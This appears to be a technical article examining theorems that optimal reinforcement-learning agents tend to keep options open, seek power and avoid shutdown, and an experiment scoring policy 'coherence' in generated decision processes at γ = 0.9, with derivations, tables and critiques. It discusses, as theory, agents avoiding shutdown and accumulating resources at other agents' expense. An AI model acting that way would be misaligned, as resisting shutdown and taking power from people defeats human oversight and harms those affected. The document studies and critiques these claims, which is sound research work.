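An individual optimal policy switches abruptly as γ rises. But Turner proves that, for any continuous distribution of rewards, the share of reward functions that favour an action is continuous in γ. So there is no particular discount factor at which optimal policies as a group begin to keep their options open.

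### What holds at 0.9

The theorem that holds at every γ does not cover the junction. An agent that chooses the single final state reaches it at the next step, while an agent that chooses the junction must spend a step there before reaching a final state, so no relabelling turns one option into the other. If the single final state also lay behind an intermediate state, the theorem would apply. With uniform rewards, the share favouring the junction would then be 3/4 − ρ²/8 + ρ³/20 for γ of at least 0.5, where ρ = (1−γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 this is 74.9%, close to the limit of 75% as γ approaches 1.

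A longer route to the three final states has the opposite effect. If the agent first passes through d states, each with its own uniformly distributed reward, the share of reward functions that favour the side with three final states is 1/2 + γᵈ/4. The table gives this share.

| γ | Junction one step before the final states | Intermediate state on both sides | Ten states on the way, none on the other side |
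|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 74.9% | 58.7% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Limit at 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Whether a discount factor of 0.9 counts as "near 1" therefore depends on how far away the options are. In a ten-state graph with short routes, 0.9 is nearly close enough. When the final states are ten steps further away, they carry only 35% of the weight, and most of the tendency to keep options open disappears.

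The theorem on final states gives no guarantee for γ strictly below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question of which actions are optimal to future work.

In the junction example, the majority can go the other way at γ = 0.9. The rewards 1, 1, 1, 0.999, 0.95 and 0 can be distributed over the six states, including the start, in 120 distinct ways. At γ = 0.9, 54 of these favour the single final state, 48 favour the junction and 18 are ties. With so many good rewards, each side usually has a final state worth about 1, so the junction's own reward, which carries a tenth of the weight, can only count against the junction. The junction gains the majority once γ passes 0.95, and above 0.999 it leads by 60 to 42.

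Turner and colleagues derive the avoidance of shutdown only for average reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the theorem for every γ as if it also showed that entering a room is better than being shut down under most reward functions. The theorem does not show this, because the agent in the example has to pass through a room's entrance before it can settle, while shutdown takes effect at once, just as with the junction and the single final state.

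### Which reward functions count

The 72.5% depends on the uniform distribution. If the rewards are drawn independently from another continuous distribution, the same for every state, the share is still 50% at γ = 0 and 75% in the limit as γ approaches 1, but it can differ in between. For example, if each reward is a constant minus an exponentially distributed loss, so that most states are about equally good and a few are very bad, the share is 3/[(2−γ)(3+γ)], or 69.9% at γ = 0.9. If the rewards themselves are exponentially distributed, so that a few states are very good, the share at γ = 0.9 is 74.6%.

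Sparse rewards can remove the dependence on γ. If exactly one of the five later states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the agent prefers the junction side in four of the five cases, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The reward distribution can also determine which action is more likely to be optimal, so the states and transitions alone are not always enough to tell. Turner gives an environment in which two actions are equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards. If high rewards are more common, so that a reward falls below x with probability x², one of the actions is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. That is 53.75% at γ = 0.5, 51.4% at γ = 0.9, and 50% at γ = 0 and γ = 1.

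The shuffling definition is meant to avoid choosing a distribution, and it applies even if one knows the exact reward function. But it gives every shuffled version equal weight. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, so a count of rearrangements predicts its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of the others. His example is a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely.

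The objection leaves the theorems intact but limits what one can infer from them. If designers chose rewards with no regard for shutdown, counting them would give a reasonable first guess about the resulting agents. If training reliably instils particular values, one can infer little about those agents from the count. How reliably training does this is an empirical question that the model cannot settle, because it includes no training process.

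Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, and the agent can stay in any of its states, it contains a copy of every option elsewhere. Going there is then optimal for most reward functions, at every discount factor. If a network of 97 such states replaced the single final state in the junction example, entering it would be optimal for 97% of uniformly drawn reward functions in the limit at γ = 1.

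One could accept this conclusion, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or one could reply that a sensible agent would see all the states of Dreamland as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds that reply plausible but points out that it abandons counting states, which was also the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The choice of states matters at least as much here as the choice of γ, because a modeller who splits one outcome into many makes it look more attractive even if the world has not changed.

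### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues state that trained policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. An appendix gives an example of how much the difference between trained and optimal policies can matter. An agent can go left, where half the actions lead to one final state and half to another, or right, where three final states are available but two of them each require one specific action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but one that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it has more power on the left.

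It is also unclear whether a trained system pursues its reward at all. Alexander Turner, the first author, later wrote, in May 2023, that the work's narrow technical claims were correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Turner argued that they rest on an unrealistic picture of the role of reward in reinforcement learning. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that changes the policy during training, and the resulting system need not aim to maximise reward. If so, the γ used in training need not correspond to the horizon of whatever the trained system pursues.

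*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes some parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever the parameters lead it to A, some rearrangement of them leads it to B instead. If each setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (a ghost, a cherry and an apple), each ranking with the ghost on top has two rearrangements that put a fruit on top, so at least two thirds of rankings favour staying alive. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

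This tendency doesn't require a long horizon. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the opening move in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player can move down, left, right or up, or jump. An agent that greedily takes the move with the highest immediate reward, as an agent with γ = 0 would, is retargetable from "down" to the other four moves. At least four times as many reward functions lead it to one of those four as lead it to "down". It favours the larger set because it is choosing among five moves, whereas in the junction example an agent with γ = 0 chooses between only two states. A preference for larger sets of outcomes is therefore evidence of foresight only if the extra outcomes lie beyond the next step. This matters when interpreting features such as the numbers of self-loops and reachable states, which Xu and Rivera gave to a classifier.

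Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful general method must be able to produce many different behaviours. Their result still counts parameter settings equally, so Thorstad's objection about rearranged values applies to it too.

Even if an agent keeps its options open, it does not follow that it would take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their model contains no other agents. Thorstad objects that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to help people would also seek. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open but argues that disempowering humans could close off options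 by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no such measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face. When two options are unranked, the general usefulness of power does not help predict which one the agent will choose. The junction at γ = 0.9 is similar under the symmetry condition. Neither side contains a copy of the other, so we cannot say which is more often optimal without knowing the distribution of rewards. The paper argues that predictions are more likely to succeed if agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

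## The 2024 experiment on generated decision processes at a discount factor of 0.9

Turner and colleagues compare single actions by how many reward functions favour each one. The coherence score extends the idea to whole policies, and the evidence that coherent policies pursue long-term reward comes from one experiment with this score. Dylan Xu first described the experiment in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as dx26 on 18 March 2024. Richard Ngo, who mentored the project, and Martín Soto were co-authors. Xu and Rivera then included the experiment in their October paper, presented as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe and trustworthy agents.

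Xu, Ngo and Soto called the score "coherence", and Xu and Rivera later called it "goal-directedness". *Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies*, a follow-up post from spring 2024, uses "goal-directed" for policies that look optimal for some reward function and "coherent" for policies that look optimal for a sparse one, with large rewards in only a few places. The sentence about long-term reward is the same in March and October, so "coherent" there still means having a high score, as it did in March.

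### Three ways to draw a policy

The score compares different ways of drawing a policy at random for a given environment.

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action at random in each state. With ten states and four actions, each of the 1,048,576 policies is equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition, each independent of the others, and then takes a policy that is optimal for those rewards.
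- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) first draws a whole number k between 1 and the number of transitions. It gives random rewards to k transitions and (almost) nothing to the rest, and then takes an optimal policy.

A policy's coherence score is its probability under URS divided by its probability under UPS. If a policy in the three-room example were optimal for a quarter of random reward functions, its score would be 2, because UPS draws each of the eight policies with probability 1/8. Replacing URS with USS gives a second version of the score.

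The scores of all the policies in an environment average exactly 1, since the URS probabilities add up to 1. A score therefore ranks a policy against the others in the same environment. It can't show that one environment produces more purposeful behaviour than another.

This version counts only exactly optimal policies, which Xu and Rivera used for the small MDPs. They point out that real agents are never exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward function, and suggest first drawing a tolerance ε and then drawing a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best.

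USS is meant to favour simple goals, but the rewards it generates are only mildly sparse. With ten states and four actions per state, there are 40 transitions, so k averages 20.5, or about two rewarded actions per state. Only one draw in ten has four or fewer rewards.

A single reward gives the agent a goal only if it is positive. An optimal policy then takes the shortest route to it from every state, and very few policies do that. Xu, Ngo and Soto remark in the March post that with k = 1 a policy will therefore often score 0. But half of the rewards between −1 and 1 are negative, and if the only reward is negative, every policy that avoids the transition that carries it is optimal. Each policy avoids 30 of the 40 transitions, and if one breaks ties at random, the draws with a negative reward are spread evenly over all policies. With k = 1, then, no policy can score below 0.5.

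The way the solver breaks ties can also affect the results. A solver that always takes the lowest-numbered of several equally good actions would return nearly the same policy for every draw whose only reward is negative. If the self-loop had the same action number in every state, this rule alone would make solved policies take self-loops more often or less often than random ones. The problem mostly affects draws with few rewards, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the results below.

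### From a classifier's output to a score

Estimating the score directly would take a lot of computation. In a ten-state MDP, the average policy appears once in about a million solved reward functions, and measuring each policy's probability would require many appearances. Xu and Rivera add that a tiny change to the rewards can rule out half of the optimal policies, for example when two routes to the same goal were previously tied.

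They estimate the reverse probability instead. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and draws a policy by URS if it lands heads or by UPS if it lands tails. A classifier trained on labelled examples then takes the policy and outputs a probability p that it came from URS. The score follows from p in three steps.

1. Write u for the policy's probability under URS and v for its probability under UPS. Since the coin is fair, Bayes' theorem gives p = 0.5u / (0.5u + 0.5v) = u / (u + v).
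2. The probability that the policy came from UPS is 1 − p = v / (u + v).
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels the common denominator, so p / (1 − p) = u / v, which is the coherence score.

In the three-room case above, u = 1/4 and v = 1/8. A perfect classifier would output p = 2/3, and (2/3) / (1/3) gives back the score of 2. An output of 0.5 gives the neutral score of 1.

High scores are hard to estimate this way because outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 look similar but correspond to scores of 99 and 999. Xu and Rivera propose working in stages, comparing URS with UPS, then USS with URS, and multiplying the two ratios. They also suggest other baselines between these, such as drawing a random value for every state, then a reward function consistent with those values, then an optimal policy.

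The derivation assumes that the classifier has access to the whole policy and the environment. In the experiment, most classifiers received only a few summary features, and each training example came from a different MDP. For those classifiers, p / (1 − p) is the average score of all random policies that share the same features. If the feature is "takes no self-loops", for instance, every policy without self-loops gets the same estimate, including some that may be optimal for almost no reward function.

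### The design

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs, each with ten states and four actions. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the agent in place. They drew rewards by sparsity sampling and used γ = 0.9 throughout. They computed an optimal policy for half of the MDPs, drew a random policy for the other half, and labelled each policy as optimal or random. They also ran versions of the experiment that compared URS with UPS and USS with URS.

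They trained two kinds of classifier: logistic regression and a small neural network with three layers, 64 units wide. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fitted coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Neither classifier received information about the rewards, because the aim was to recognise optimal behaviour without knowing what it was optimal for. The classifiers used three sets of inputs.

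The first set of inputs consisted of the raw policy, the full list of transition probabilities and the discount factor. For ten states and four actions, that makes 411 numbers, with ten for the policy, 400 for the transitions and one for γ. In principle they contain everything except the rewards. But action 3 in state 5 leads to a different place in each MDP, so the action number has no fixed meaning, and logistic regression cannot look up where the action leads. Xu and Rivera suggest that a graph neural network would suit these inputs better because it takes the connections between states into account. The discount factor did not help the classifiers, because it was 0.9 in every example.

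The second set of features described loops. In a deterministic MDP with finitely many states, an agent that follows a fixed policy must eventually return to a state it has visited, and from then on it repeats the same loop. The features are the number of steps before the agent enters the loop and the length of the loop, for each starting state. Xu and Rivera compare optimal behaviour to exploring and then exploiting, because the agent travels to a high-reward part of the graph and then circles there. A long approach might mean that the agent passed up nearer loops for a better one, and a long loop can include more rewards.

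The third set of features was based on Turner and colleagues' work on power. One feature adds up the number of "out-arrows" from each state the agent reaches, which is the number of states it could move to next. The other records whether the policy takes a self-loop in each state. An agent that keeps its options open should pass through states with many out-arrows, while an agent that takes a self-loop permanently gives up every other option.

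The three rooms illustrate how these features behave. The table adds up the distances and out-arrows over the three possible starting rooms, counting every room the agent visits. Each room has two out-arrows.

| Policy | Steps before the loop | Length of loop | Self-loops taken | Out-arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to C and stay | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Stay in A; from B, go to C and stay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
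| Pace between A and B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 14 |

With the original rewards, the first policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 and the second at γ = 0.5. Every feature that differs between them does so in the expected direction. The first, more patient policy travels further, takes fewer self-loops and passes more exits. But the pacing policy takes the fewest self-loops and passes the most exits of all.

### What separated solved policies from random ones

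The number of self-loops taken was the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then distance to the loop. Policies that took more self-loops were less likely to be solved ones, while those with more out-arrows were more likely to be. Xu and Rivera say this matches, "with weak confidence", what one would expect if coherent policies tended to preserve options. They estimated the uncertainty in the accuracies by generating 30 independent classifiers for each set of features.

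The case of γ close to 1 shows why self-loops are so informative. If every state can reach every other and no two loops have the same average reward, an optimal policy with γ close enough to 1 leads from every state to the loop with the highest average reward. It takes a self-loop in at most one state, and only if that self-loop is the best loop. If one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop, a random policy takes 2.5 self-loops on average, and only 24% of random policies take one or none. A rule that labels a policy "solved" when it takes at most one self-loop would be right for every solved policy and for 76% of random ones, an overall accuracy of 88%.

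At γ = 0.9 the contrast should be weaker, because a good self-loop can be worth keeping when the best loop is several steps away. The reason for the contrast is still much the same. Staying put forever is only worthwhile where the reward for it is high, but a random policy stays put regardless of the reward.

Combining several sets of features added only about one to four percentage points of accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the features overlap heavily. For example, if a policy takes a self-loop in some state, then from that state the distance to the loop is 0, the loop length is 1, and the only exits the agent passes are that state's own.

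The neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression. Xu and Rivera conclude that a different kind of network is needed. Another possible explanation is that the summary features contain little information that the two models had not already used, in which case no classifier restricted to those features would do much better.

The result for loop length depends on Xu and Rivera's choice to attach rewards to transitions, which means a loop through several states can have a higher average reward than any self-loop. If rewards depended only on the state, a patient agent could always go to the best state within reach and stay there, so its loop would have length 1 and long loops would be a sign of a random policy.

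Xu and Rivera take the results as evidence that their score is connected to power-seeking and optimality. But the connection to optimality is partly built in, because the policies labelled "solved" are optimal by construction and Xu and Rivera chose the features for their links to optimal behaviour. The experiment also shows that these features still separate optimal policies from random ones in generated graphs at γ = 0.9, where the theorem on final states gives no guarantee.

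The pacing policy shows why the features are poor evidence of a distant goal. It looks more coherent on self-loops and out-arrows, the two best predictors, than the policy of going to C and staying there. The policy that goes to C looks more coherent only on distance to the loop, the weakest of the three. The features may still predict the score correctly, because pacing is optimal whenever the moves between A and B give the highest rewards. A policy can therefore score well without pursuing a distant goal.

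### Sparse and dense rewards looked the same

The classifiers could not distinguish USS policies from URS policies using these features. Xu and Rivera conclude that their features and classifiers are insufficient for that version of the score.

In the March post, Xu, Ngo and Soto report that the two sampling methods gave nearly equal results in their small MDPs, which would make them hard to tell apart. They still find it a little surprising that the classifier failed to do so, because the USS-to-URS ratio is the quotient of two ratios that the classifiers could estimate. But two ratios can both be far from 1 and have a quotient close to 1. If a policy is eight times more likely under both USS and URS than under UPS, a perfect classifier comparing USS with URS would output 0.5. The mild sparsity of USS makes this likely, since a typical draw leaves rewards on about half of the transitions.

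Xu and Rivera introduced USS partly because policies drawn this way should be far-sighted, able to take account of consequences many steps ahead. With few rewards in the graph, an agent usually has to travel to reach one. The claim about long-term reward would have gained some support if the USS policies had differed from the URS policies in the expected direction, for instance by travelling further before they looped, but the experiment found no such difference.

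A difference would not have shown much about the discount factor either, because even an agent with a very low discount factor will travel a long way to the only reward available.

### Environments with less structure

Classification was also harder in MDPs with less structure. In one type, Xu and Rivera drew the transition probabilities for each state and action from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Every action could lead to any state, with varying likelihood. They drew 10,000 random reward functions and found an optimal policy for each. They described the resulting distribution of policies as "roughly uniform", and the most common policy appeared between one and three times. Greater sparsity did not make the distribution less uniform.

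If optimal policies are spread evenly over all policies, every score is 1 and there is nothing for the measure to detect. The spread could plausibly be close to even. When every action can lead to any state, the actions in a state have similar futures, so the choice between them depends mostly on their immediate rewards, which are random.

But the count of the most common policy is a weak test of uniformity. Suppose these MDPs also had ten states and four actions. 10,000 draws contain about 50 million pairs, and under a uniform distribution each pair matches with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so about 48 pairs would match. The expected number of matching triples is 0.15, so the most common policy would appear twice in about 86% of runs and three times in nearly all the rest.

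Counts of two and three therefore fit a uniform distribution, but a count of one does not, because 10,000 uniform draws from a million policies would almost never all differ, and any unevenness makes repeats more likely. If the most common policy appeared only once in some runs, those runs must have had more policies to draw from, or fewer draws. With 13 states and four actions, there are 67 million policies, and 10,000 uniform draws would all differ nearly half the time, so the test becomes weaker as the number of policies grows.

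Very uneven distributions also fit the reported counts. With a million policies, a policy 50 times as likely as average would appear an average of 0.48 times in 10,000 draws, and would appear more than three times in only about one run in 700. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least four times, a policy would have to be about 800 times as likely as average.

The test can even miss unevenness that affects every policy. If nine tenths of all policies were never optimal and the remaining tenth were equally likely to be optimal, each with a score of 10, the most common policy would still appear no more than three times in about 70% of runs. A classifier that recognised the favoured tenth would be right 95% of the time, since it would misclassify only a tenth of random policies.

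Counting all the matching pairs would have been much more informative. The expected number of pairs is 48 times the average score of the policies that URS produces. The uneven example would give about 477 pairs, compared with 48 for a uniform distribution, where chance variation is only about seven pairs either way. Even an average score of 1.5 would probably have been detectable.

The finding about sparsity can hold only at moderate levels of sparsity. If a single state-action pair has a positive reward and the rest have none, the optimal policy is to take that action and return to it as quickly as possible, whatever the size of the reward, so there are at most 40 different optimal policies. If each of 10,000 draws had a single reward, about half of those rewards would be positive, and at least one policy would have to appear more than a hundred times. Even ordinary USS would break the pattern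 in a fixed MDP of this size. One draw in 40 has a single reward, and that reward is positive in about 125 of the 10,000 draws. Those draws share at most 40 optimal policies, so at least one policy should appear four times or more.

Xu and Rivera found a similar but slightly weaker result for deterministic MDPs in which each action leads to a random state and nothing guarantees a self-loop. Part of the explanation may be that the best feature, the number of self-loops a policy takes, is less informative in these MDPs. If each action leads to one of ten states at random, a random policy takes only one self-loop on average, not 2.5 or more, so an optimal policy that takes none or one no longer stands out. The guaranteed self-loops therefore probably account for much of the classifiers' success. Xu, Ngo and Soto chose to guarantee them because self-loops play a role in the theorems on power.

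### What supports "pursue long-term reward"

The sentence about long-term reward appears in an appendix, next to the theoretical argument that myopic policies should have low scores. That argument doesn't depend on the experiment.

Xu, Ngo and Soto conclude in the March post that coherent policies pursue high-reward areas even when these are relatively far away. The experimental evidence for this is that, at γ = 0.9, optimal policies take fewer self-loops than random ones and reach states with more exits. None of the features used in the experiment measures where the rewards are, how far the agent travels to reach them, or what it gives up on the way. The closest feature is the distance to the loop, which was the weakest of the three predictors.

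Journeys in these graphs also tend to be short. If one action in each state is a self-loop and the other three lead to random other states, a random policy takes about 1.2 steps on average to enter its loop. In such a graph, about nine tenths of the other states are within three steps of a typical state, and the average distance is about two steps. An optimal policy that crosses the graph to reach the best loop therefore takes only about one step more than a random policy takes to enter its loop. This shows that the agent looks beyond the next reward, but an agent with a horizon of three or four steps might often take the same path.

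Xu, Ngo and Soto caution that navigating to high-reward areas of a graph may differ from making high-impact changes to the world, which seem more relevant to the risks from AI.

The experiment compares optimal policies with random ones, both from MDPs with γ = 0.9, so it can show that optimising makes a difference but not how much of that difference is due to the discount factor. Xu, Ngo and Soto acknowledge that their results could change with a different γ, such as 1, or with a different sparsity or standard of optimality. A direct test would solve the same MDPs with the same rewards at several discount factors, including some low ones, and check whether self-loops, out-arrows and distances change as γ rises.

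## The coherence score calculated at other discount factors

Xu and Rivera kept γ at 0.9 throughout their experiment, but in very small worlds one can calculate the coherence score exactly at any discount factor, without a classifier. If every transition has its own random reward, all policies score exactly 1 at γ = 0, and differences appear only as γ rises. In a world with two states, most of the difference is present by γ = 0.9.

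### No signal at γ = 0

An agent with γ = 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under URS, the rewards of a state's four actions are independent draws from the same distribution, so each action is the best with probability 1/4. Draws are also independent across states, so with ten states each policy is optimal with probability (1/4)¹⁰. Each policy has the same probability under UPS, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 for every policy.

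Under USS, too, all policies are equally likely at γ = 0 if the solver breaks ties at random. Where an action leads doesn't matter at that discount factor, and swapping the rewards of two actions in one state turns any sparse reward function into an equally likely one.

At γ = 0, no classifier could distinguish solved policies from random ones with more than 50% accuracy, whatever features it received. Any difference between the two groups at γ = 0.9 comes from the agent taking later rewards into account.

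This result holds only under two conditions, one of which is that each action leads to a single state, as in the main experiment. If actions have uncertain outcomes and the reward depends on where the agent ends up, an action's expected reward is an average over several draws, which varies less than a single draw. Suppose one action has a certain outcome and each of the other three can lead to a great many states. The expected rewards of those three are all close to 0, so the certain action is best about half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

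The other condition is that rewards are assigned to transitions. Xu and Rivera also allow rewards on states. Two actions that lead to the same state then share a reward, so the best actions in different states are no longer independent. Turner's result that all actions in a state are equally likely to be optimal at γ = 0 applies to each state separately, so it does not imply that all complete policies are equally likely.

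### A world with two states

Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and in each the agent can stay or go to the other. There are four policies. The agent can stay in both states, leave both and so alternate between them forever, stay in 1 and leave 2, or stay in 2 and leave 1. UPS draws each policy with probability 1/4, so a policy's score is four times its probability under URS.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the rewards for staying and g₁ and g₂ the rewards for going, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Drawing them between −1 and 1 instead gives the same optimal policies. The probability that pacing is optimal follows in four steps.

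1. An agent that paces from state 1 receives g₁, g₂, g₁ and so on, which is worth (g₁ + γg₂)/(1−γ²).
2. Staying for one step and then pacing is worth s₁ plus γ times that amount. Pacing is at least as good when s₁ ≤ (g₁ + γg₂)/(1+γ).
3. The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so a uniform s₁ falls below it with a probability equal to its value. For state 2, the corresponding probability is (g₂ + γg₁)/(1+γ).
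4. The product of the two, averaged over g₁ and g₂, is the probability that pacing is optimal. The average of g₁g₂ is 1/4 and the average of g₁² or g₂² is 1/3, so

P(go, go) = [(1+γ²)/4 + 2γ/3] / (1+γ)².

Staying in both states takes a little more work.

1. Staying in state 1 forever is worth s₁/(1−γ), and going to state 2 and staying there is worth g₁ + γs₂/(1−γ). Staying is at least as good when g₁ ≤ (s₁ − γs₂)/(1−γ). In state 2 the condition is g₂ ≤ (s₂ − γs₁)/(1−γ).
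2. Suppose s₁ is the larger, and write s₂ = t × s₁. The condition for state 2 can hold only if t is at least γ. At γ = 0.9, the two self-loops must therefore have rewards within 10% of each other.
3. For a given t, averaging over s₁, g₁ and g₂ gives (t−γ)/(1−γ) × [1/3 − (1/12) × ((1−γ)/(1−γt))³].
4. Integrating this over t from γ to 1, and doubling it to include the cases where s₂ is the larger, gives

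P(stay, stay) = (1−γ)(3+4γ) / (12(1+γ)).

The two settling policies are mirror images, so each has half of the remaining probability. The table lists the scores, the average number of self-loops in a solved policy, and the accuracy of a perfect classifier that compares URS with UPS.

| γ | Stay in both | Pace | Each settling policy | Average self-loops taken | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
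| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 55.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 61.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62.4% |
| Limit at 1 | 0 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 62.5% |

The scores at 0.9 are already close to the limit, partly because the world is so small. The agent is never more than one step from the better self-loop, so even a modest horizon is enough to make it leave the worse one.

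At γ = 0.9, even the best possible classifier is right only 61% of the time. It labels a policy "random" if the policy stays in both states and "solved" otherwise, so it mislabels three quarters of random policies as "solved".

### Why pacing scores well

Pacing has the highest score when γ is between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 it ties with the settling policies, and above 0.5 they score higher.

This happens because a little foresight changes the agent's choice only when the two immediate rewards in its present state are nearly equal. In those cases, the better of the two averages 1/2, while the best immediate reward in the other state, the larger of two independent draws, averages 2/3. A slightly far-sighted agent therefore has a reason to leave, whichever state it is in. Even an agent with γ = 0.1 takes slightly fewer self-loops than a random policy, though it hardly pursues a distant goal.

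At higher discount factors, the agent also considers what it will do after it leaves. Near γ = 1, pacing is optimal only if the average of g₁ and g₂ is higher than both s₁ and s₂. This holds for 29% of reward functions, which is still more than the 25% that UPS assigns to pacing.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses the pacing policy as an example of incoherence in a comment on dx26's post. If the agent leaves A for B when it could have stayed, B should be more useful for its later goal, but if it also leaves B for A, the reverse should be true. No later goal fits both choices unless the agent is indifferent. By the same reasoning, a policy of staying put in either state is also incoherent, and only the settling policies are coherent. The coherence score ranks the settling policies first only when γ is above 0.5, and it rates pacing above neutral at every γ above 0. The two tests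 disagree because random transition rewards can make moving between the states worthwhile in itself, while Wentworth counts only a goal at the end.

The disagreement disappears when rewards are assigned to states. Each state leads directly to the other, so the best policy is again to go to the state with the higher reward and stay there. Each settling policy scores 2 and the other two policies score 0, whether γ is 0.01 or 0.99.

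### Counting self-loops in ten states

In connected graphs of ten states, where one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop, the number of self-loops an optimal policy takes also falls as γ rises. This number was the best feature in the experiment. A greedy policy (γ = 0) takes 2.5 self-loops on average, as a random one does, because the self-loop has the highest reward in a quarter of cases. As explained earlier, a Blackwell-optimal policy takes at most one if a single loop has the highest average reward.

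A patient policy takes one self-loop if the loop with the highest average reward is a self-loop, and none otherwise. Only loops that visit no state twice need comparing, because *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that one of these achieves the best average reward when that average is the same from every starting state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best of the ten self-loops gives 0.91 on average. If the other three actions in each state lead to three different states chosen at random, the graph also has about five loops through two states, nine through three and sixteen through four, but a longer loop has a high average only if nearly all its transitions have high rewards. The best loop is a self-loop about 80% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats the loops as independent. The average number of self-loops therefore falls from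 2.5 at γ = 0 to about 0.8 as γ approaches 1.

From these figures one can work out the average score of all policies with a given number of self-loops.

| Self-loops taken | Share of random policies | Average score at γ = 0 | Average score near γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1 | about 3.6 |
| One | 19% | 1 | about 4.2 |
| Two or more | 76% | 1 | 0 |

Policies with one self-loop score slightly higher than those with none, as in the two-state world. A logistic regression that gives every self-loop the same negative weight cannot represent this, because it ranks policies with no self-loops first. This reduces its accuracy only a little, since both groups score well above 1 and a classifier should label both "solved". The small loss may be one reason the neural network did no better than logistic regression.

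Optimal policies at γ = 0.9 can differ more from those in the limit γ → 1 with ten states than with two. Suppose the best self-loop gives a reward of 0.95 and is two steps away, and each step on the way gives 0.5. The agent prefers its current self-loop if that loop gives more than 0.86 at γ = 0.9, or more than 0.94 at γ = 0.99. If the rewards of the other nine self-loops are spread evenly between 0 and 0.95, on average 0.8 of them exceed the lower threshold and fewer than 0.1 exceed the higher one. An optimal policy at γ = 0.9 could therefore easily take one more self-loop than a Blackwell-optimal policy, though still fewer than a random policy.

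The limit of one self-loop also depends on the states being connected. If the generator chooses the other three destinations at random, roughly a quarter of graphs contain a state that cannot be reached from any other. If that state has a high-reward self-loop, an agent that starts there should stay, but agents that start elsewhere need another loop, so the optimal policy can take two self-loops.

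Self-loops are also less informative about a policy when they are a small share of the available actions. *The min mean-weight cycle in a random network* (Mathieu and Wilson, 2012) studies large graphs in which every state leads directly to every other state but not to itself, and each transition has a random cost. It looks for the loop with the lowest average cost, which is equivalent to finding the highest average reward when costs are treated as negative rewards. The paper proves that as the graph grows, the length of the best loop stays bounded in 47% of cases and grows without limit in the rest.

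If every state in this model is given a self-loop, the same method gives a 28% chance that the best loop is a self-loop. A random policy in such a graph takes one self-loop on average, because only one action in each state is a self-loop. The best rule based on the number of self-loops is then to label a policy "solved" if it takes none. This rule is right about 67% of the time, compared with the 88% calculated earlier for ten-state graphs with guaranteed self-loops.

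### Do myopic policies score low?

Xu and Rivera offer what they call a loose argument that myopic policies tend to have low scores. It has five steps.

1. In some state s, a myopic policy takes the action a with the highest next-step reward.
2. If the policy is also optimal for this reward function, the reward for a must be very high.
3. Many other policies also take a in s, and they are optimal in s as well.
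4. The myopic policy is only one of these many policies, so its probability under URS is low.
5. Its score is therefore low, and the same reasoning applies to USS.

Step 1 defines myopia in terms of a reward function, but the score depends only on the policy and the environment. Every policy is greedy for some reward function, so this definition doesn't single out a set of myopic policies. The claim makes sense only if it is about the policies that greedy agents would have under randomly drawn rewards.

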